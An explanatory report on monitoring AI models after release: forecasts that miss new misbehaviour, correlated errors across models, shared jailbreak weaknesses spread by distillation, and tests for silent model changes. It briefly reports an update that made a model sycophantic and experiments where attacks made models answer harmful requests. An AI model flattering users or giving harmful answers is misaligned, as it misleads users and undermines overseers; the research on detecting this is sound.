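Every forecast based on elicitation probabilities needs a test for whether a reply shows the behaviour being forecast. Before its April 2025 update, OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy among those it used to approve releases. It could not have learned from an accurate forecast of dangerous chemical advice that the model would start to flatter people.

Williams and colleagues' simulation method has a new model continue old conversations, and it includes a search for new kinds of misbehaviour. But they put the detection limit at about 0.003% of replies. If a model gives 100 million replies a day, a new kind of misbehaviour just below that limit would appear nearly 3,000 times a day.

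The way people use a model can also change after the test. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes and warn that attackers may adjust their queries. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two collections of queries can be almost identical overall while their riskiest queries differ by any amount. In their proof, a new group of queries makes up only two in every N. If N is 100 million, no ordinary comparison would detect the group, but 100 million real queries would contain about two from it, and those could be the riskiest.

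For more common misbehaviour, changes in how people use a model may matter less. Williams and colleagues traced the errors in their forecasts for GPT-5.4, and most of the largest seemed to come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as mismatches in the software that generated the replies or tools that behaved unrealistically. With a perfect simulation, changes in what people asked would have made the forecasts wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That result covers only ChatGPT users over the life of one model. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the analysis for banks or hospitals because, as OpenAI points out, companies usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers. Public conversations from WildChat gave Williams and colleagues weaker but still useful forecasts.

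The forecasts also count queries or replies, not organisations. If a model gives 100 million replies a day and one in 100,000 is bad, there are 1,000 bad replies a day. The forecast is the same whether those replies are spread over 1,000 deployers, who each correct one letter, or all reach one group of hospitals in the same morning.

The experiment with 100,000 sets of instructions comes closest to counting deployers, because each set stands for one product. Jones and colleagues used it to forecast the share of sets under which the model would choose a bad action, with an average error of about a factor of 11. But a model generated the instructions, and each set counted equally, whether it stood for a hobby project or a national health service. To estimate how many banks and hospitals one fault would reach, a provider would need its customers' actual instructions and the amount of work each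 customer sends.

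## Whether different models fail on the same cases

Counting the organizations that use one model would still miss those that use another provider's model that makes the same mistake. If the bank's model misreads 4/9/2026 as 9 April, a hospital's model from a different provider may misread it the same way. Two models have *correlated errors* if they fail on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent.

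### Three measures on ten answers

Suppose the software company behind the bank's complaints tool gives two models ten multiple-choice questions with four options each.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | B | D | A | C | A | B | D | C | B | A |
| Model 1 | B | A | A | C | C | B | B | C | D | A |
| Model 2 | B | D | A | C | C | B | B | C | A | C |

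Each model gets six questions right. Both are wrong on questions 5, 7 and 9, and they choose the same wrong option on questions 5 and 7. Model 1 is also wrong on question 2, and model 2 on question 10.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* mainly measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. Here they agree in 2 out of 3 such cases, or 67%. If they picked at random among the three wrong options, they would agree 33% of the time.

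Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also take account of questions that only one model gets wrong. Their *correlated wrong-answer agreement* is the number of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number on which at least one is wrong. In the table, this is 2 out of 5, or 40%. If the company sends a clerk every question on which the two models disagree, the clerk will see questions 2, 9 and 10 but not 5 and 7. The measure is therefore the share of questions with at least one wrong answer that the comparison misses. Because a model may answer differently each time, Tieman and Markou put each question to each model five times and counted all 25 pairs of answers.

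In an earlier study, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, ignored which wrong answer the models gave. They were interested in people who get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with, which they called *outcome homogenisation*. For k models with failure rates p₁ to pₖ, they calculated

H = (share of cases on which all k models fail) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ).

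The denominator of H is the rate at which both models would fail on the same question if their failures were independent. In the table, each model fails on 40% of the questions, so this rate is 16% (40% × 40%). Both models actually fail on 30% of the questions, so H is about 1.9. An H of 1 would mean that the models fail together as often as independent ones.

Comparing H between accurate and poor models can be misleading. Two models can't both fail more often than the better one fails, so H can't exceed 1 divided by the higher of the two failure rates. Its maximum is 2.5 for two models that each fail 40% of the time, and 100 for two that each fail 1% of the time. At an H of 2, the poor models share 80% of their failures, while the accurate ones share only 2% of theirs.

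### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

All three measures can be high even if the models have no flaw in common. Suppose a test has 900 easy questions, each of which a model has a 2% chance of getting wrong, and 100 hard ones, each with a 60% chance. Two such models, with independent errors on each question, each fail on 7.8% of the test. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would fail on 0.6% of the questions. Instead, both fail on 3.6%, almost all of them hard questions, so H is about 6.

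Those joint failures matter as much to the bank as any others, but how to reduce them depends on their cause. If the two models share a flaw, adding a third model without it would help, but if the complaints are hard, a third model will probably fail on them too.

A tempting wrong option has a similar effect on agreement when both models are wrong. If 80% of wrong answers to a question go to one option and 10% to each of the others, two independent models that both get it wrong will agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), twice the random rate. Tieman and Markou correct for this. They look at how often pairs of the other models in their study choose the same wrong answer, call the average h, and calculate the agreement that would be expected by chance:

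expected = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂).

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The corrected score is

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

In the table of ten answers, the observed value is 0.4 and the fraction is 0.25. If the other models spread their wrong answers evenly, h is 1/3 and κ is 0.35. If they nearly always choose the same wrong option, so that h is 0.8, κ drops to 0.25.

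The correction still assumes that errors fall on questions at random, so hard questions continue to raise κ. It may also correct too much, because if all the models choose the same wrong option after learning the same mistake, it treats that agreement as chance. It is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of models than for judging how many mistakes the bank's model and the hospital's share.

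Mistakes in the test are harder to correct for. Suppose 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong option marked as correct. Two good models will usually both choose the correct option on these questions, and the test will record a shared error. If each model actually gets 5% of questions wrong, independently and with errors spread evenly across the wrong options, the two will give the same answer on 87% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each gets 40% wrong, the figure is 35%, barely above the 33% expected by chance. So a few bad questions can make accurate models' errors look much more correlated than those of inaccurate models.

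### Hundreds of models on the same questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
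| Pairs of models above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Tempting wrong options could explain much of the gap between the random and actual rates, so the averages are weak evidence of shared flaws. Differences between pairs of models are more informative, because all the models on a leaderboard answered the same questions.

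One pair of models on Helm was nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers to only about four of them. The difficulty of the questions is very unlikely to explain this much agreement. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A bank that had bought one as a check on the other would in effect have bought the same model from two suppliers.

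The study then estimated why some pairs agreed more than others. On Helm, accuracy mattered most. An average pair agreed on 60% of its shared errors, while the estimates imply about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, less than a shared company (nearly 7) or a shared base architecture (nearly 8).

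More accurate models also made more correlated errors in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs themselves and found that more accurate models more consistently departed from the human ratings in the same direction as each other.

However, imperfect answer keys could produce this pattern in all three datasets. The study treats the leaderboards' answers as correct, and the example with 20 bad questions shows how that can make good models look alike. The résumé ratings have the same problem, because if a person rates a résumé too low, every good model will seem to rate it too high. If the human's ratings and each model's had equal amounts of random error, the measured errors of two independent models would have a correlation of 0.5, and this would rise as the models improved. The average in the study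 was about 0.65. The study acknowledges that résumé ratings are subjective, and that better models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the right one. More accurate models may well share more of their mistakes, but the size of the effect will be uncertain until someone repeats the analysis on questions with carefully checked answers.

In the same study's hiring simulation, which used many models, H was about 60 with 20 employers. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model ranked highest. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have had no interviews, but around 20% had none. Poor candidates probably account for part of the excess, as with the real applicants whom pymetrics screened, especially since every employer was filling the same job.

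Correlated errors also affect tests in which one model grades another. If model 1 in the table of ten answers used its own answers to grade model 2, it would award 7 out of 10, although model 2 got only 6 right. The study found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones. A developer that relies on an automatic grader could therefore miss the faults that the grader shares with the model being tested.

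Exam questions differ greatly from the bank's letters, which have no answer options to choose from. The newest Claude model in the résumé data is also from October 2024. But leaderboards already collect the answers needed to repeat the analysis for newer models, and the study urges them to publish the correlations regularly.

### Experiments on shared data and shared models

Leaderboard results can't show why two models fail on the same cases, because models from the same company usually share training data, methods and architecture all at once. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tried to separate some of these influences using much smaller models.

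They first tested the effect of sharing training data. Using American census records, for example, they trained one model to predict whether a person had a job, another to predict income relative to the poverty line and a third to predict health insurance. In one version, all three models learned from the same people's records, while in the other, each learned from different people in the same census. Across three datasets and four kinds of model, H was generally higher when the models had learned from the same people, though in some cases sharing made no difference or lowered H. The two versions had almost identical error rates, so a test of accuracy would not have revealed the difference in H.

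Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some were adapted from CLIP, a foundation model trained on a large collection of images and text, while others were trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs alone. The researchers expected the models adapted from CLIP to fail on the same people more often than the models trained from scratch, but they found the opposite. They suggest that the models trained from scratch had picked up quirks of the celebrity collection, and that CLIP's broader training made the models adapted from it less prone to this.

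Joint failure was more common among the models built on CLIP when the researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a small final step than when they adjusted all of it. They found the same with the language model RoBERTa. But a method that changed only 0.08% of RoBERTa's parameters gave about the same H as one that could change all of them, so the share of parameters that models have in common predicts joint failure poorly.

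Most deployers today send instructions to a foundation model without retraining it, which is closer to leaving CLIP unchanged. That might make shared failures more likely than they were with the more heavily retrained versions, but we can't estimate the size of the effect for a bank and a hospital from an experiment with earrings. The language experiment did not include models without a shared foundation, so it shows only that the method of adaptation affects how often models fail on the same cases.

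### Estimating joint failure from ordinary text

A deployer looking for a second model usually can't inspect the training data or parameters of either one. Tieman and Markou looked for signs of difference in what the models write. They collected 50 replies from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file-compression program. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of two replies, and C(xy) is the size when the program compresses them joined together, the distance between them is

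[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

If two replies compress to 600 and 650 bytes separately and share no patterns, they compress to 1,250 bytes together and the distance between them is 1. If shared patterns reduce the total to 1,000 bytes, the distance is about 0.62.

Two replies can also compress well together because they use the same characters equally often. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters in each reply, repeated the comparison and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled texts could account for. The remaining distance depended on the order of the characters, and they used it as an indirect measure of how differently two models generate text. They then tested whether it predicted κ on ten benchmarks that they had not used in the measurement.

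Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer failures. The average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failures was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their replies were in meaning. Average κ fell from 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. It barely differed between the pairs whose replies were most and least similar in meaning (0.141 and 0.139).

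The correlation of −0.22 is weak and accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval included zero on six of them. The result also depends on how Tieman and Markou analysed the data. The compression distance before the shuffling step had a correlation of +0.10 with joint failure, the opposite direction from the one expected, and estimates with other adjustments for accuracy ranged from −0.03 to −0.14. Even the pairs of models whose writing was least alike shared more failures than the chance formula predicts.

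A software company could calculate this distance for any two models without help from their providers. Tieman and Markou did not combine any models and test the result, so it is unknown whether calculating the distance would lead the company to a better choice. They also tested the models without a deployer's instructions or other software, either of which could make two models' mistakes more alike.

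### Trading agents in a simulated market

Benchmarks score each answer separately, but in a market each trade can move the price, and other traders then react to the new price. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied this with AI agents (models that act on their own decisions) that bought and sold an asset.

They split each agent's trades into a part that responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. If the remainders are independent, they mostly cancel out when many agents trade. If their average correlation is ρ and each has a variance of σ², the variance of the average remainder across N agents is

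(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks only the first term. In Ross and colleagues' data, the variance was 0.021 for one model and the second term was 0.010. The formula gives a variance of about 0.011 for eight models, compared with 0.003 if they were independent.

To find out what affects ρ, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 market scenarios and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs. Pairs of more capable models, as measured by general benchmarks, had more strongly correlated remainders. Whether both models came from the same provider made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures.

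That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The paper's appendix lists eight models for these experiments, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Three pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, so they are not 21 independent observations. In the Hugging Face leaderboard data, which has about 60,000 pairs, sharing a company did make a difference.

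The finding about capability has other possible explanations too. A weak model that trades erratically will not correlate much with anything, so stronger models could look more alike just because they are more consistent. The remainder also includes reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions. Some of those reactions may be sensible, so a correlation between remainders doesn't necessarily mean that the models make the same mistakes.

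Whether similar behaviour did harm in the simulated market depended on the information the agents received. Ross and colleagues varied the share of AI agents in the market, with the other traders buying and selling at random. With accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of agents rose. In another version, every agent also read comments in each round falsely claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. The average pricing error in a market made up only of agents was then five to seven times as large as in one made up only of random traders. The share of the agents' trades that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68% with the false ones, depending on the model.

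Here the agents failed together because they all read the same false comments. Each simulated market contained only one family of models alongside the random traders, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of providers would have done better. Ross and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests that a mixture would remove the part of the correlation that comes from a shared model family, but not the part that comes from shared circumstances. In real markets, traders can also choose their sources and trade many assets. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern exists outside finance.

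### Shared weaknesses and shared teachers

Models may share weaknesses that never show up in answers to ordinary questions because only an attacker would look for them. Testing each model separately can't reveal how much these weaknesses overlap. Suppose two pools contain five models each, and an attacker can compromise all ten. In the first pool, each attack works on only one model. In the second, one attack works on three models, and the other two each require a separate attack. To compromise four of the five models, the attacker needs four attacks in the first pool but only two in the second.

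Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, turn this count into a measure. *Systemic adversarial robustness* is

k / M,

where M is the number of models in the pool and k is the smallest number of distinct attacks that between them compromise at least a chosen share of the models. For a share of 80%, it is 0.8 in the first pool and 0.4 in the second. A low value means that a few attacks are enough.

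Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used the measure to study *distillation*, in which developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Distillation is a cheap way to pass on a strong model's abilities, but it could also pass on its faults. If the teacher misreads British dates, the student might learn to misread them too, even if it comes from a different company and has a different architecture.

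The first experiments used small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Twenty of these programs, with varied designs, learned from 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher. After this training, fewer distinct attacks were needed to compromise 85% of the programs, although the average program was not noticeably easier to attack than before.

The researchers took two pools of language models, one of six and one of eight, and trained them first on outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs of a Claude Opus model. They counted a model as compromised if it gave a harmful answer to a request it should have refused. The table gives the average number of distinct attacks needed to compromise every model in the pool.

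| | Pool of six | Pool of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| After further training on Claude's outputs | 1.7 | 3.8 |

By the end, a single attack compromised, on average, half of the pool of six. Most of the decline in that pool followed training on Claude's outputs, while most of the decline in the pool of eight followed training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

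These declines don't prove that the students inherited weaknesses from their teachers. Further training of any kind might weaken a model's refusals, and if every model becomes easier to compromise, one attack will tend to work on more of them. In a separate pool of ten small models, systemic robustness fell by 15% during training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. The larger drop in systemic robustness is consistent with shared weaknesses, but the paper reports no comparison in which each student had a different teacher. That comparison, with the same amount of training, could separate the effect of a common teacher from that of further training.

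The counts are also upper limits, because a better search might find attacks that each work on more models. A lower count after distillation could be partly due to the same search becoming more successful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a limit on the error from choosing attacks one at a time, but not on the error from failing to find the best ones.

The experiments are weak evidence of how easily someone could attack a particular bank or hospital. The language models were fairly small, the researchers could inspect their parameters, and the six in the smaller pool had had no safety training. A commercial provider may keep its model's parameters secret and add filters around the model. Giving harmful answers is also a different failure from falsely promising a refund, and models that share one weakness may not share the other.

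Still, distillation creates a dependence that lists of suppliers don't record. Suppose the software company backs up its main model with another developer's open-weight model, which was trained on the main model's outputs. The two models have different names, owners and perhaps architectures, and they may run in different data centres. The company could measure how often they make the same mistakes by testing both on old complaints for which it already knows the right answers. But if each model makes a particular mistake only once in 1,000 complaints, the company would need many thousands of complaints for the test.

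## Detecting changes and faults after release

A comparison of two models on old complaints holds only for the versions tested, and a provider can change either model the next day. Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models under unchanged names and that businesses train them further for special tasks. Either kind of change can unintentionally alter a model's behaviour on other tasks. Server faults can also make a model's answers worse while its parameters stay the same.

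### What each party can see

The provider receives every request and can see how long each answer took and whether the request produced an error code. Privacy rules may limit how much of the text its engineers can read. The provider usually doesn't learn what happened next, such as whether a clerk corrected a letter or a bank paid out too much.

The bank sees only its own share of those consequences. If its letters get worse, it can't easily tell whether the cause is the model, the software company's instructions or a new kind of complaint. The public sees only what providers choose to put on their status pages and what users post on complaint sites. The totals on complaint sites, like Ookla's figures, also depend on how many people use each service.

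Suppose 200 banks each use the same AI model to draft 500 letters a day, and a fault spoils one letter in 500. The provider's servers record all 100,000 daily requests as successful. Each bank gets about one faulty letter a day, which a clerk corrects and forgets. Nobody sees the pattern because each bank sees only its own errors, as happens when hospitals keep error reports in their own files.

### How to test whether a model has changed

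Sending a model the same old complaints again can reveal a silent change, but one old answer and one new answer aren't enough, because the wording is partly random. The usual test has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and settings.
2. Send each prompt several times and keep the answers.
3. Send the same prompts again later.
4. Work out how often an unchanged model would produce two sets of answers that differ this much.

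Say the software company sends one old complaint to the model ten times in January, and one of the ten drafts admits fault. In March it sends the same complaint ten more times, and seven drafts admit fault. If the model has not changed, the months are just labels, and the eight admissions could have fallen in either group. So the company shuffles all 20 drafts and deals them into two groups of ten, over and over. The share of deals that split the admissions at least as unevenly as 7 to 1 is

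2 × [C(10,7) × C(10,1) + C(10,8)] / C(20,8) = 2,490 / 125,970 ≈ 2%,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. An unchanged model would therefore give a result like this about one time in 50. Statisticians call this a *permutation test*.

If the company repeats the test every day, chance alone can produce a one-in-50 result several times a year. If it investigates every result whose probability is below 5%, an unchanged model can cause up to 18 false alarms a year. With 20 prompts, each tested separately, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day can reach 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of prompts, which gives a threshold of 0.25%. The result from ten drafts a month no longer meets this threshold, but 20 drafts a month with the same proportions would, because the probability then falls to about 0.02%.

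A company can also combine the results for all its prompts into one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) converts each probability p into tan[π(0.5 − p)], averages these values and converts the average back into a probability. The converted value is very large when p is small and close to zero when p is near one half, so one strong result can still count when the others show nothing. For example, if three prompts give 1%, 40% and 60%, the average is about 10.6, which converts back to 3%. This matters if a dishonest reseller recognises some of the test prompts and sends only those to the real model.

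When a test finds no change, the company also needs to know how large a change the test could have missed. In Kaplan's example, a bad behaviour rises from 0.4% of answers to 0.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% threshold, the company would need about 4,000 answers from each version.

### ChatGPT in 2023 and Llama in 2024

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew early attention to changes in models after release. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same tasks, including classifying 1,000 numbers as prime or not. GPT-4's accuracy on the numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

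The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of a decline in GPT-4's mathematical ability than it seems. In March the model worked through the division step by step, as the prompt asked, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June it skipped the steps, answered in about four characters and called almost every number composite. Half of the test numbers were composite, so it got about half right. On a test of only composite numbers, the June version would have scored nearly 100% and might have looked like an improvement.

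OpenAI offered the two versions as separate dated releases, so the study compared known updates and did not detect a silent one. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that comes closer to doing so. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name in the API, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a formal statistical test. They measured how alike two answers are by counting the positions at which both have the same character or word-piece, and then calculated

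average similarity within the old answers + average within the new answers − 2 × average between old and new.

Suppose two old answers match at 30 positions on average, two new answers at 34, and an old and a new answer at 22. The result is then 30 + 34 − 2 × 22 = 20. If the model hasn't changed, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. Shuffling the answers, as in the example of the 20 drafts, shows how large the result could be by chance.

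With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median *power* of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included storing the parameters with less precision to save money and adding a hidden statistical watermark to the text. Gao and colleagues then compared Meta's published Llama models with the versions that nine companies sold access to in summer 2024. Of 31 *endpoints* (addresses at which a company serves a particular model), 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's originals. At the 1% significance level used, chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one such result. Each audit cost under $1.

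A difference in the answers does not necessarily indicate a fault. On programming tasks, the size of that difference accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed. One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

### Cheaper tests in 2025 and 2026

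An audit that costs under $1 becomes expensive when it is repeated every hour on hundreds of endpoints. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheaper method. Before a model writes a *token* (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every token it could write, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back and averaged these logarithms over repeated requests. If the averages for three tokens later move by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the model's score is 0.2. A permutation test then shows whether that score is higher than the usual noise would produce.

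*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text it returns. The method looks for *border inputs*, which are prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the response. At the model's lowest randomness setting, nearly every other prompt gets the same first token each time, but a border input gets a mixture. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

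Suppose the software company finds a prompt to which the model begins half its replies with "Dear" and half with "Thank". It sends this prompt ten times a day and raises an alarm if all ten replies begin the same way. An unchanged model will set off the alarm on one day in 512, or about once in 17 months. A model that now always writes "Dear" will set it off on the first day. But if the change only shifts the balance to 90% and 10%, all ten replies will begin the same way on just 35% of days, so on most days the company would notice nothing.

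In both studies, the researchers tested their methods on small models they had altered slightly, for example with a few steps of extra training. The score in the table is the probability that an altered model looks more changed than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.50. The cost is for one test an hour for a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

| Test | What the API must return | Score | Cost per year |
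|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Text and probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The first three rows come from the 2025 study and the last from the 2026 study. The 2026 study used more models and some smaller alterations, so the gap of 0.02 between the two new methods means little. The difference in cost is much too large to result from these differences between the studies.

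The 2025 study used OpenRouter, a service that sells access to hundreds of models, and only 23% of the endpoints it could reach there returned probabilities. During the study, OpenAI also began to require at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token request there. Border inputs can be used on a larger share of endpoints, since the 2026 study found them for 78% of 131 endpoints.

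### What outsiders found when they watched

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and their colleagues tested 189 endpoints every hour. To keep false alarms rare, they compared each day's answers with the next day's and counted a change only if the score was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the parameters are public.

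The providers did not confirm any of these changes. Of those the researchers contacted, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The 2026 study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, but the endpoints and the rule for counting changes differed between the studies, so this isn't evidence that changes became more common.

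These results provide little evidence about the models that a large bank is most likely to use. Most of the endpoints in the 2026 study were cheap. The ten providers in the 2025 study included OpenAI but not Anthropic or Google, and the researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Neither method shows whether the letters have become worse. Chauvin, Le Merrer and their colleagues suggest running the cheap test first and investigating more fully if it detects a change. The software company could do this by rerunning its old complaints. It could also monitor the letters it already produces. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the linguistic features of a model's texts from different times, and suggests that developers collect such texts routinely. But the bank's letters will also change when its customers complain about new things.

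### When only some requests go to a different model

A company that resells access could send a tenth of its customers' requests to a cheaper model and keep the difference. This is hard to detect because honest hosts also alter the text when they choose different levels of randomness, add hidden instructions or discourage repeated words. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, found signs of a different model behind some of the endpoints it examined. It also warns that passing an equality test doesn't certify honest service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

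*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, distinguishes a host's settings from a substitute model by how each affects a batch of replies. A host's settings tend to make all the replies slightly more or less surprising, while a substitute model adds a few very odd ones. The method corrects for the overall shift, then counts the replies that still lie more than three standard deviations from what the advertised model would write. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of the 16 settings tested. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 apparently honest endpoints. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, set to tolerate the same honest variation, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison.

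The method sometimes failed to detect when an older model of the same family and size replaced the advertised one. With ordinary user settings, it caught a 10% substitution 69% of the time when the older model's replies came from one host, but never when they came from the developer's own platform. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model, so the bank could use it to check a host of open-weight models but not to check Claude.

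Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, need only samples from a trusted source. They ask models for random numbers, which models choose with biases of their own, and estimate the share of requests that went elsewhere as

(f − a) / (q − a),

where f is the share of untypical answers from the suspect endpoint, a is the share from the real model and q the share from the substitute. If these are 14%, 2% and 42%, the estimate is 0.12 / 0.40 = 30%. At that level of substitution, for pairs of models that the method can tell apart well enough, it had an average power of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1.7%. It also found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, which Zhang and colleagues put down to numerical precision and low-level software. A test this sensitive needs a decision about which differences count.

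### Drift that reasoning can hide

The bank cares more about particular behaviour, such as whether the model admits fault or follows a harmful request, than about whether any token has changed. Kaplan built a test for changes in such behaviour. He first compared two samples from the same model to see how much they differ by chance. He then trained two small open-weight models on medical advice with a known share of subtly harmful answers. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers rather than from the AI judge that graded them, so asking more questions improved the test more than a better judge would.

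One of the two models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until 90% of the advice in its training was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose, and its measured internal activity shifted steadily too. Suppose the software company runs its monthly checks with reasoning on and later turns reasoning off to save money. The model's behaviour could change that day, even though its parameters had drifted months earlier and no check had found a problem. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately in two small models, so it is unknown how often this happens in commercial ones.

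### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is a detailed public account of three overlapping faults in the systems that ran Claude. The faults did not involve the model's parameters.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing error begins to send some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers |
| 25–26 August | Two software changes introduce two more faults |
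| 29 August | A routine change in how servers share work makes the routing error more common |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the change behind the second fault |
| 4 September | It deploys a fix for the routing error and removes the third fault from Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | It removes the third fault from Opus 3 |
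| 18 September | The routing fix has reached the last platform, Amazon Bedrock |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A bank that drafted 500 letters a day with the model would have had about four sent to the wrong servers. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. The two figures are compatible because, at a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The share of requests affected also varied by provider, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's cloud.

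The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third began with an attempted repair. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most likely next token, because two steps of the calculation used different precision and gave different results for which token was most likely. Engineers added a workaround. The following August, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug in how the chips selected the most likely tokens. Whether that bug appeared depended on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on.

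Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month, and it deployed the routing fix 30 days after the error began. It had tests, spot checks and small trial groups, but the tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often reaches a good answer despite an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't show a single cause, and nobody at first connected the jump in complaints on 29 August with a routine change made that day.

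Customers learned the dates even later. On 9 September the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a status notice that gave the start and end dates of two of the faults and said the first had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. He remarked that this had gone on for almost a month. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. Anthropic published the 16% figure with its full account on 17 September. The company wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders have no way to check this.

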